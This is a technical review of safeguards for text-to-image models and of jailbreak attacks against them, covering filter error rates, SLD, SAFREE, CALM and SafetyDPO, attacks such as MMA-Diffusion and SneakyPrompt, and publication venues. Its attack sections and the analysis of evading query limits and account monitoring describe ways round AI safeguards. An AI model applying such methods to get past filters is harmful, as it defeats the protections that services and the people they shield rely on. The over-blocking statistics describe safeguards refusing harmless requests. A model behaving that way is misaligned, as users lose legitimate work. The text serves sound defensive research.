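Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. (The numbers are invented.) Its filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful prompts and 19,980 harmless ones, 20,930 in all, and only 4.5% of the flagged prompts are harmful. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless prompts it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

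$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one harmless prompt in 1,050. Latent Guard was 82.8% accurate on synonyms. If it made errors equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, it would flag 17% of harmless prompts. A higher threshold would reduce these false flags but let more harmful prompts through.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. In the example, a service that refuses every flagged prompt turns away 19,980 harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones. It could instead send the 20,930 flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate filter, which would check only 2% of the traffic.

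### How existing filters perform

The benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful ones, including 2,000 from a jailbreak method. The last column of the table applies the formula above to a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that would be correct |
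|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 0.6% |
| Azure's moderation service | 32.4% | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.2% |

None of these filters both caught most of the harmful prompts and rarely flagged harmless ones. GPT-4o flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. With a few examples added to its instructions, it flagged 28.7% of them and still caught 86.7% of the harmful ones.

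OpenAI's moderation service could improve without retraining. It had the best score in the test, 0.933, on a measure that considers all possible thresholds (1 is perfect), so its low catch rate comes largely from a high threshold for flagging prompts. It also seems to follow a narrower policy, since it flagged 5.1% of the prompts that Jin and colleagues counted as copyright infringement, while GPT-4o flagged 88.2%.

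The image filters had similar trouble. GPT-4o did best, catching 86.4% of 5,439 harmful pictures and wrongly flagging 2.9% of 6,000 harmless ones. The classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* caught 53.5% of the harmful pictures, LlavaGuard 44.9%, Q16 41.0% and OpenAI's moderation service 4.0%. LlavaGuard was also slow, taking 12.6 seconds per picture.

### Steering the sampler

A filter can only block a request or let it through. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, steer the picture away from unsafe content while the model draws it. Their method, SLD, uses a text c_S that lists about twenty unwanted things, such as violence, nudity and drug use, and subtracts a safety term γ inside the formula for classifier-free guidance:

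$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\right]$$

$$\gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the latent. Let D be the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the unsafe text at that position. Then

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|D|) & \text{if } D<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

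where s_S sets the strength and λ is a threshold. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a factor that cannot exceed 1.)

The safety term switches on only when D is below λ and a warm-up period at the start of sampling is over. The layout forms during the warm-up, so the safety term mostly changes details. A momentum term, omitted here, strengthens changes that keep the same direction from step to step.

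Suppose that at one position the prediction is 0.20 without a prompt, 0.50 with the prompt and 0.51 with the unsafe text, and take s = 7.5, s_S = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. Ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. With SLD, D is −0.01, which is below the threshold, so μ is 1. The safety term is then 0.31 and guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.31) = 0.125, so the prompt has almost no influence at this position. If the prompt's prediction were 0.60, D would be 0.09 and guidance would work as usual. The test is crude because it also applies the safety term where the prompt's prediction is far below that of the unsafe text.

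Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts, using Q16 and NudeNet to detect inappropriate pictures.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold λ | Inappropriate pictures | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD off | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
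| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

The detectors wrongly flag about 9% of harmless pictures, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly everything they could reliably find. But I2P is an easy test for a safeguard. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel its prompts, they judged 36.3% to be safe or irrelevant. Zhu's counts showed that SLD barely reduced nudity on explicit prompts. SLD also needs three noise predictions per step instead of two.

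### Changing the prompt's vectors

Other methods intervene earlier, between the text encoder and the image network. SAFREE collects the vectors of many unsafe words and finds the main directions they share. It then removes those directions from the prompt's token vectors. In simplified form, a token's vector h becomes

$$h'=\left(I-UU^{\top}\right)h$$

where the columns of U are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the unsafe directions. If the only unsafe direction were (1, 0), a token at (0.6, 0.8) would move to (0, 0.8). The method needs no training, and the owner can change the list of words at any time.

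Removing a direction does not specify what the model should draw instead. *PurifyGen* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a list of safe concepts as well as a list of unsafe ones. It compares each token with both lists and changes only those closer to the unsafe list, moving them towards the safe one.

*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks for the same purpose. A classifier takes the prompt's vectors and the unfinished latent as input, so it can detect unsafe content in the emerging picture as well as in the words. When it does, other networks determine which tokens to change, in which direction and by how much. In the paper's example, the prompt "A naked woman sits on a rock by a waterfall" produces a clothed woman in the same setting. The add-on works with other compatible versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining.

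### The limits of one notion of unsafety

Methods like SAFREE rely on unsafe prompts sharing a feature that software can find once and remove everywhere. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested this assumption in *Keep It CALM*. They wrote 30 unsafe phrases for each of seven categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content, and examined the vectors that a text encoder produced.

The categories' main directions overlapped about as little as those of unrelated harmless topics, and far less than those of groups of dog breeds. Directions computed from six categories covered the seventh poorly. Adding more directions did not close the gap, and removing them also distorted phrases about medical emergencies, historical wars and combat sports, which lie close to unsafe phrases.

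Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5% of new unsafe phrases and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones, but it also flagged 27.0% of the harmless phrases on neighbouring topics. The test used short phrases rather than full prompts, and a better classifier might make fewer errors. Still, a filter with a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts can have a much higher rate for doctors or history teachers.

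CALM compares the prompt with pairs of phrases, one unsafe and one harmless, and selects up to three categories where the prompt is closer to the unsafe side. It then moves only the unsafe tokens, by the smallest distance that brings them to the harmless side. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it also removes the part of the guidance that points in the unsafe direction. If no category matches, CALM changes nothing.

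The table gives the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that still produced nudity.

| Safeguard | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX.1 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 69.6% | 73.4% | 62.0% |
| SLD | 64.6% | 70.9% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 30.4% | 72.2% | 32.9% |
| CALM | 7.6% | 24.1% | 43.0% | 19.0% |

SAFREE had almost no effect on FLUX.1, and even CALM let through more than 40% of prompts. The researchers adapted SLD and SAFREE to the newer models themselves, so better settings may exist. They did not test CALM against an attacker who has its list of phrase pairs, and they expect such attacks to be harder to stop. Generating an image took 7.7 seconds with CALM and 5.5 seconds without a safeguard.

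### Preference training

SafetyDPO, which several of the researchers behind Latent Guard published in 2024, builds the safeguard into the weights. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers first applied to language models. The training data consist of pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one safe (x⁺) and one unsafe (x⁻). Let e_θ(x) be the squared error of the model's noise prediction for a noisy version of picture x, and e_ref(x) the same error for a frozen copy of the original model. The usual loss for diffusion models is

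$$L=-\ln\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\left(e_\theta(x^+)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\right)-\left(e_\theta(x^-)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\right)\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls when, compared with the original model, the model gets better at predicting the noise in the safe picture or worse at predicting it in the unsafe one.

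When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 100 and training lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.01 and raises the error on the unsafe one by the same amount, the bracket becomes −0.02 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss would fall just as far if the error on the safe picture stayed the same and the error on the unsafe one rose by 0.02. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the model has become better at drawing the safe picture.

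Unlike ESD, preference training requires pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. But the safe picture gives the model an example of what to draw instead, and the pairs can cover scenes that no single word describes. Developers can't legally build such pairs for child sexual abuse material. Further training could also weaken the safeguard, as it does with many erasure methods.

### Harmless requests that safeguards block or change

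No single SLD setting suits everyone. The weak setting can remove nudity from clearly pornographic pictures but leave it in oil paintings. An adult artist may want this, as Schramowski and colleagues point out, but a service for children would need a stronger setting. On pornographic prompts, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger settings produced more clothing.

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and its safety checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The test was small, but it shows that CLIP's associations can make a filter stricter for one person than for another.

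The model itself may cause similar differences. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the word "body" after the names of 50 countries. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. Even an accurate image filter would therefore block prompts about Japan far more often, although they are just as innocent. With SLD, the rate fell to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average.

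Users can tell from a refusal that a safeguard has intervened, but they may not notice when Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) suppresses content. Someone who asks for a picture of a field hospital and gets one without injuries may assume that the model draws badly. Schramowski and colleagues warn that SLD could be used for censorship, and urge anyone who uses it to state which content it suppresses.

### Combining layers

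Commercial services combine several of these safeguards, though public information about them is limited. According to Liu and colleagues (2024), Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use word lists, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 combined word lists, a language model that processed the prompt and an image classifier. Newer models have since appeared, so this account is more reliable for the types of safeguard used than for their current settings.

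In benchmark tests, GPT-4o-mini missed 16% of harmful prompts and the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier missed 46% of harmful pictures. If their errors were independent, using both filters would let through only about 7.5% of harmful requests, but it would also block 17% of harmless ones, more than either would alone. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because content that neither filter was built to detect would pass both.

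Jin and colleagues tested this pair of filters against five jailbreak methods on seven image models, with 400 harmful requests. No method produced a harmful picture more than 8.25% of the time. Two methods got past both filters with about half of their prompts, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless because the rewording that hid the request from the filters had also removed much of its content.

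## Jailbreak attacks on image generators

A jailbreak is an input that makes a guarded image generator produce a picture its safeguards are meant to prevent. If the system filters both prompts and pictures, three things have to happen together. The input must pass the prompt filter (T), the picture must pass the image filter (I), and the picture must show the forbidden content (H). The success rate is

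$$P(\text{success})=P(T)\;P(I\mid T)\;P(H\mid T,I)$$

Suppose that 60% of an attacker's prompts pass the prompt filter, half of the resulting pictures pass the image filter, and 20% of those show what the attacker wanted. The attack's success rate is 6%, but a paper that counts everything that passes the prompt filter as a success would report 60%.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Vaguer wording may get a request past the prompt filter but remove its content, as Jin and colleagues found when they tested two filters together. An image filter is most likely to catch a picture that clearly shows the content.

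Many researchers use an image filter to decide whether a picture is unsafe. They then count every picture the filter flags as a successful attack, although a service with that filter would have withheld the picture. Tests of erased concepts usually check only the picture's content, because the edited models run without filters.

### Attacks that need model weights

These attacks use a network's weights to calculate which changes to an input will have the desired effect. The attacker may not need the target's weights, because an open model with a similar text encoder can be used instead.

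Yijun Yang and colleagues developed such an attack in *MMA-Diffusion* (2024). They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce prompts that contained no listed sensitive words. For 83.4% of these prompts, at least one of four pictures was unsafe. The same prompts succeeded 73.7% of the time on SDXL and 76.7% with Safe Latent Diffusion, although the attack had not used either system. Three image classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, determined which pictures were unsafe, so these rates do not cover the second condition.

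The results on Midjourney come closer to the full definition. In late 2023, 22% of the prompts for sexual content passed the service's moderation. Of those, 18% produced a sexual picture in at least one of four tries, so the overall success rate was 4%.

Another version of the attack alters an uploaded picture so that the edited result passes the image filter. The test used 60 pictures of computer-generated people and relied on human judges. Against a prompt filter and Stable Diffusion's safety checker together, at least one of four edits succeeded for 85.5% of the inputs. This result meets all three conditions, but *Mirage* (2026), a paper on another attack, points out that MMA-Diffusion assumes the attacker has inside knowledge of the checker. Against two checkers that the attack had not used, the rate fell to 29.1% and 20.0%.

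A company can therefore gain some protection by keeping its image filter private. But secrecy can also hide a filter's gaps, as it did with Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

### Attacks that query a service

Other attacks need only ordinary access to a service. Software submits a prompt, checks whether the service returns an image and what the image shows, and uses the result to reword the prompt for the next attempt.

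In *SneakyPrompt* (2023), Yuchen Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to guide this search. They started from 200 forbidden requests and tested several filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The table gives some of the results.

| Safeguard | Original requests blocked | Altered prompts that passed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
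| Text classifier | 94% | 78.8% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 63% | 100% | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.2 |
| DALL-E 2's safeguards | 100% | 57.2% | 24.5 |

The attack got past six filters on Stable Diffusion 96.4% of the time on average, using 14.7 queries. Some of this success didn't depend on the attack, since the safety checker let through 37% of the original requests. Learning from the responses mainly reduced the number of queries, as a brute-force search also got past the safety checker every time but needed 1,094 queries on average.

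These rates count prompts that passed a filter. To assess the content, the researchers measured the Fréchet inception distance between the generated pictures and a set of real explicit ones. It was 187 for DALL-E 2, compared with 113 for unfiltered explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion and 299 for pictures of cats and dogs. The DALL-E 2 pictures were therefore closer to the real explicit pictures than the cat and dog pictures were, but this distance doesn't measure how many of them were explicit.

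SneakyPrompt scored much lower in a later comparison on Stable Diffusion. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded for 37.9% of prompts when any of four pictures counted, and for 20.2% with a single picture. Different prompts, different settings and the stricter measure may each explain part of the gap.

Altered prompts of this kind often contain words that make no sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, considered these words easy to detect, and *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) makes the same criticism of SneakyPrompt.

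### Requests rewritten by a language model

A language model can restate a forbidden request in fluent sentences that look harmless. The attacker needs no access to the image model's weights, and some methods prepare the prompt without querying the model.

Much of the research now takes this approach. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 25 attacks in *A Survey on Risks and Governance of Content Generated by Visual Generation Models*, and 13 of them use a language model. They find that rewriting a whole sentence hides its purpose better than replacing single words, but makes the image model less likely to draw what the attacker wants. *AutoPrompt* (2025) reports that its readable prompts also worked on commercial services such as Leonardo.Ai. Three of the SneakyPrompt researchers have since used language models too, in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*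 (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Some methods train the rewriting model on feedback from the target, which takes a lot of computation. *JANUS* (2026) replaces that model with a much smaller component and trains it on the outcome of the whole system, including the filters. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, its success rate over eight tries was 43.2%, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method. If the tries were independent, the rates per try would be about 7% and 4%, close to what Jin and colleagues measured against a pair of filters.

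### Attempts by ordinary users

Someone without technical skill can attempt a jailbreak by rewording the prompt by hand. Mustafa and colleagues tested five general kinds of rewording on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts for each kind on each service. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%. The four services differed by less than ten percentage points on every kind of rewording, which is too little to rank them with samples of this size.

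The paper defines success by all three conditions, but the rates are hard to interpret. The researchers relied on existing safety checkers and their own inspection of the pictures, and they acknowledge that other people might judge them differently, as might a service applying its own policy. For example, some of the pictures show sculptures, which a service may allow. The researchers report no success rate for plain requests on these services, so it is unclear how much the rewording helped. Users who made sexualised pictures with Grok in 2025–26 did not need to reword their requests.

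### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A filter that reduced the chance per attempt to 0.2% would lower this to about 10%.

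A query limit reduces k instead. With ten attempts a day, the same attacker has an 18% chance of success on the first day, but 76% after a week. Someone with ten accounts could make 100 attempts in one day and have an 87% chance of success.

Account monitoring can stop the attacker earlier. If a service suspended an account after five refusals, and every failed attempt produced a refusal, the attacker's chance would be about 10%. But some attempts fail without a refusal, so they look like normal use. Midjourney refused 39 of the 50 MMA-Diffusion prompts for sexual content, and nine of the other eleven produced no sexual picture. A strict rule would also affect innocent users. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts, someone who makes 500 pictures will collect about ten flags. Monitoring the share of prompts flagged would be fairer than counting flags, though an attacker could lower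 that share by mixing in harmless requests.

According to Liu and colleagues' survey, attacks that query the target repeatedly are easier to detect, while those prepared elsewhere are less likely to trigger a limit or an audit. An attacker can search for prompts on an open model and send the service only the most promising ones.

Users can also share a prompt that works, so a limit on each account does not limit the group. In the *SneakyPrompt* tests, prompts that had passed DALL-E 2's safeguards once always passed again. On Stable Diffusion, prompts that had passed the safety checker or an image classifier passed again only 59% to 72% of the time, because new starting noise produces a different picture. A service can block a shared prompt after finding it, but slight rewording may get around the block.

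Real attempts are not independent. About 32% of the 300 MMA-Diffusion prompts, ten for each of 30 targets, succeeded on Midjourney across all themes. If the attempts had been independent with equal chances, at least one prompt would have succeeded for about 98% of the targets. The actual share was 83%, because some targets were much harder than others. The formula for independent attempts is still useful for comparing safeguards, but with an average success rate it overestimates an attacker's chance of getting the content that a service guards best.

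### Harmless concepts that form a harmful picture

Some requests contain nothing that a filter would block. A syringe is harmless in a picture, and so is white powder, but together they can suggest drug use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied 51 such pairs. They wrote F(x) = 1 if x is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and looked for concepts v₁ and v₂ such that

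$$F(v_1)=1,\qquad F(v_2)=1,\qquad F\left(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\right)=0$$

where G(v₁ ⊕ v₂) is the picture that the model makes from both. The pairs cover hate, violence, restricted goods, public crises, sexual content and harassment. Language models proposed candidate pairs and wrote prompts for them, and three experts checked the results.

The researchers tested 13 models and counted a picture only if it showed both concepts and had the harmful meaning. The table gives some results for text prompts, converted from the paper's defence rates.

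| Model | Both concepts appear | Harmful pictures, all prompts | Harmful pictures when both concepts appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 41.5% | 85.3% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 95.8% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems much safer than the newer models mostly because it often fails to draw both concepts. When it draws both, the picture is usually harmful. Better instruction-following therefore increases the risk, as it did in the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark.

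The rate for FLUX.1 is inflated, because the researchers discarded any prompt for which that model failed to draw the concepts. They also told the language model to write prompts that brought out the harmful meaning, so the results don't measure how often such pictures arise by accident. They tested GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model, on only 510 of these prompts, compared with 5,851 for each of the open models.

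Users can also combine harmless pictures into a harmful one. When the researchers gave GPT-image-2 one picture of each concept and asked it to merge them, 66.8% of the results were harmful. When they asked it to add the second concept to a picture of the first, 30.1% were harmful, largely because only 41.2% of the results contained both concepts.

A filter that judges words or objects one at a time cannot detect harm that arises only from their combination, however accurate it is on each one. Listing the dangerous pairs is impractical because a vocabulary of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 concepts, and which of them are harmful depends on culture and changes over time. Blocking every picture with a syringe and white powder would also block some pictures used to teach pharmacy.

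Zhang and colleagues report that existing image filters missed many of these pictures. Detectors they trained on some of the pairs did worse on new pairs, and concept erasure gave only local protection and could damage harmless pictures. A filter would have to assess the whole scene, preferably together with the request, and also account for what the combination means to the people being targeted.

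*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) and *TYPO* (2026) present attacks in which the harmful content is readable text inside the picture rather than an object or a scene. A classifier trained to detect nudity or blood is unlikely to flag such text.

### Open models and commercial services

In the 2023 tests, commercial services usually resisted attacks better than open models with added filters, but they differed greatly from one another. SneakyPrompt bypassed DALL-E 2's safeguards much less often than the filters on Stable Diffusion. MMA-Diffusion's overall success rate for sexual content was 38% on Leonardo.Ai, almost ten times its rate on Midjourney. Midjourney was much weaker on other themes. The success rate for bloody images was 27.7%, and Midjourney's moderation blocked none of the prompts for well-known people.

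The 2026 results of Mustafa and colleagues show no such advantage. The same five kinds of rewording succeeded for 16% to 52% of individual images on Stable Diffusion and 49% to 74% on the four services. This is weak evidence that commercial safeguards have become worse than having no safeguards, because the prompts and judging differed and newer models follow instructions better.

Success rates for plain requests are a useful baseline for judging an attack. *PC²* (2026), a study of politically controversial pictures, reports three such rates for Google's Nano-Banana Pro, ranging from 66% to 87%. With the attack, the rates ranged from 83% to 87%, and the highest did not change. Most of the attack's apparent success on Nano-Banana Pro therefore came from requests the service already allowed.

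Companies have said little in public about these attacks. According to ZME Science, OpenAI updated its models in response to SneakyPrompt, while Stability AI was still working on its defences. Such an update may block the published prompts without preventing a new search from finding others, and outsiders can check only by running the attack again.

Researchers often cannot repeat a test on a commercial service. *PC²* tested ChatGPT's interfaces for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the image model gpt-image-1. By the time the paper was written, some of these interfaces were no longer public and OpenAI had replaced gpt-image-1 with gpt-image-1.5. The researchers argue that their results still indicate how commercial systems behave, but nobody can now check the original figures on the same system. Mustafa and colleagues name the services they tested but not the versions, so a later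 team that got a lower rate could not tell whether the model, the filters or the policy had changed. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep the same weights and filters and rerun the test, but the results may not apply to a company's private safeguards.

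## Who publishes this research and where

Several research communities study the safety of image models, and they test models and define success differently, partly because of their habits. Computer scientists publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences. The main ones for this research are CVPR, ICCV and ECCV for computer vision, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, and IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and CCS for computer security. FAccT and AIES cover the social effects of computing. Many researchers first post a preprint, a version that peer reviewers have not yet approved.

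### How many papers there are

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, counted technical papers on the safety of six kinds of large AI model. They searched using keywords for types of model and threat, then manually removed papers that were not technical or not about safety. Of the 390 remaining papers, 20 dated from 2021 or earlier, 24 from 2022, 123 from 2023 and 223 from 2024.

Diffusion models accounted for 28.7% of these papers, second only to language models at 33.6%. That share is 112 papers, but the survey's outline lists one of them twice, so there are 111. By the dates in the reference list, one is from 2018, four from 2022, 39 from 2023 and 67 from 2024. The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 is a more likely cause of this growth than the release of ChatGPT, because Stable Diffusion gave researchers a capable image model they could download and alter. Ma and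 colleagues link the overall growth, across all types of model, to ChatGPT.

Across all six kinds of model, 60% of the papers dealt with attacks and 40% with defences, and Ma and colleagues concluded that defences need more attention. Of the diffusion papers, 56 are on attacks and 55 on defences, but 23 of the defence papers concern intellectual property, including watermarks and ways to protect pictures from imitation. Without those 23, attacks make up 64% of the diffusion papers. Of the remaining 32 on defences, 22 are about concept erasure, seven about backdoors and three about steering the sampler. By this count, erasure is well covered and the shortage is in other defences.

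In a 2026 count of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, a language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, not including NeurIPS). These figures don't measure how fast research on image models grew, because they cover all AI safety, put fairness in a separate class and leave out vision and security conferences.

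### A tally by venue

The table below is an original tally based on the venue printed for each paper in two reference lists. The bias figures come from the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, and the rest come from Ma and colleagues' list. One paper, on an early method for editing a model's weights, is in both lists, so the 103 entries represent 102 papers.

| Subject | Papers | Vision conferences | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Security venues | Fairness and language conferences | Other venues and workshops | Preprint or no venue |
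|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | 22 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Jailbreak attacks | 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Backdoor attacks and defences | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Protecting pictures from models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Social bias | 36 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

One might expect erasure papers at vision and machine-learning conferences, poisoning and jailbreak papers at security and vision conferences, and bias papers at fairness and language conferences. Erasure fits best, since 13 of the 17 papers with a venue appeared at vision conferences or NeurIPS and none at a security conference. Three of the five jailbreak papers with a venue appeared at security conferences. If subject had no effect on venue, the probability that all three security papers among these 22 would be about jailbreaks is

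$$\binom{5}{3}\Big/\binom{22}{3}=\frac{10}{1540}\approx 0.6\%$$

That makes coincidence unlikely, although the calculation treats the survey's choice of papers as if it were random.

Surprisingly, none of the 20 papers on backdoors appeared at a security conference, and only one appeared in a security journal. The first backdoor attacks on diffusion models appeared at CVPR in 2023, and the Rickrolling attack on text encoders appeared at ICCV the same year.

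Ma and colleagues' survey omits Glaze (USENIX Security, 2023) and Nightshade (IEEE S&P, 2024), and including them would change the tally. LightShed, which removes the perturbations of both tools, followed at USENIX Security in 2025. The survey does include AdvDM (ICML, 2023) and Anti-DreamBooth (ICCV, 2023), which also protect pictures by altering them. Research on protecting artists is therefore divided between security conferences and those for vision and machine learning, and the tally includes only the second group.

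Bias research is spread across different kinds of venue. Of the 11 bias papers with a venue, five appeared at vision conferences, one at FAccT, and two in a publication series of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language conferences.

The next table gives the same entries by year.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | – | ICCV 3, other 2 | CVPR 3, ECCV 3, other vision 1, NeurIPS 3, other 2, preprints 5 |
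| Jailbreak attacks | Preprint 1 | CCS 1, preprints 2 | IEEE S&P 1, CCS 1, CVPR 1, ICML 1, preprints 4 |
| Backdoor attacks and defences | – | CVPR 2, ICCV 1, other 1, preprint 1 | ECCV 1, NeurIPS 1, ICML 1, security journal 1, other 4, preprints 7 |
| Protecting pictures from models | – | ICCV 1, ICML 1, ICLR 1, other 1, preprint 1 | CVPR 6, other 2 |
| Social bias | Preprint 1 | ICCV 4, CVPR 1, FAccT 1, ACL 2, other 2, no venue 17 | NeurIPS 1, preprints or no venue 7 |

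Research on concept erasure grew fastest, from five papers in 2023 to 17 in 2024. The apparent fall in bias papers is misleading, because Wan and colleagues finished their survey early in 2024 and could not include later papers. Some dates can also be a year late, because some reference lists give 2024 as the year for papers from the December 2023 NeurIPS conference.

### Selection and the lag of preprints

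All of these numbers depend on the surveys' selection criteria. Ma and colleagues searched for technical papers on particular threats, which did not include social bias. Wan and colleagues started from the most-cited papers on bias and fairness and followed citations in both directions, which favours papers that were already well known. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues chose papers from leading conferences. The nine they named include IEEE S&P and CCS but not USENIX Security, FAccT or AIES, so a tally based on that survey would partly reflect this choice of conferences.

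Preprints also distort the tally, because many later appear at a conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and the later survey *Safety at Scale* cite the same fifteen erasure papers. The first lists seven of them as preprints, and the second gives a venue for six of those seven, four at vision conferences and two at NeurIPS. The surveys also share ten papers on jailbreak attacks. The first lists seven of these as preprints, and the second gives a venue for two of those seven, CCS in both cases.

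Some of this lag comes from outdated citations. The earlier survey cited *Unsafe Diffusion*, one of the two CCS papers, as a preprint even though it had already appeared at CCS in 2023. Ma and colleagues cite UnlearnDiffAtk as a preprint, although it appeared at ECCV in 2024. Correcting that entry would bring the count of jailbreak papers to two at vision conferences and three at security conferences.

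The effect is largest for bias, where the tally lists no venue for 25 of the 36 papers. At least six of those 25 are also in Zhang and colleagues' *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which includes only peer-reviewed work. Naik and Nushi's audit of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, another of the 25, appeared at AIES in 2023, and *Stable Bias* appeared at NeurIPS that year. The tally therefore can't show where most bias research is published.

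### Teams that work on several problems

Some researchers work on more than one of these subjects. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt co-wrote Safe Latent Diffusion (CVPR, 2023), the Rickrolling backdoor paper (ICCV, 2023) and Fair Diffusion. In 2023, he and some of the same colleagues also published a study in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* on look-alike letters from other alphabets.

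The same people often build an attack and then a defence. Seven researchers worked on both UnlearnDiffAtk, which restores erased concepts, and AdvUnlearn, an erasure method trained to resist such attacks. Three of the six researchers behind MMA-Diffusion, which gets past safety filters, also worked on GuardT2I, which detects adversarial prompts. People who have built an attack know how defences fail, but they may design their defence around the attack they know best, so tests by other teams are especially valuable.

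At least one of the surveys comes mostly from universities. The preprint of *Safety at Scale* lists 26 institutions, and only two, ByteDance and Sea AI Lab, are companies or company laboratories.

### What each community values

Conferences do not publish a formula for accepting papers, so the best evidence of what reviewers reward is what researchers choose to report.

Security papers have to state their threat model. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access and goal, and by how much of the prompt changes. An attack is more persuasive if it works on a system people use, as SneakyPrompt (IEEE S&P, 2024) did on DALL-E 2. Computer vision conferences also publish attacks on such systems, including MMA-Diffusion (CVPR), which attacked Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai.

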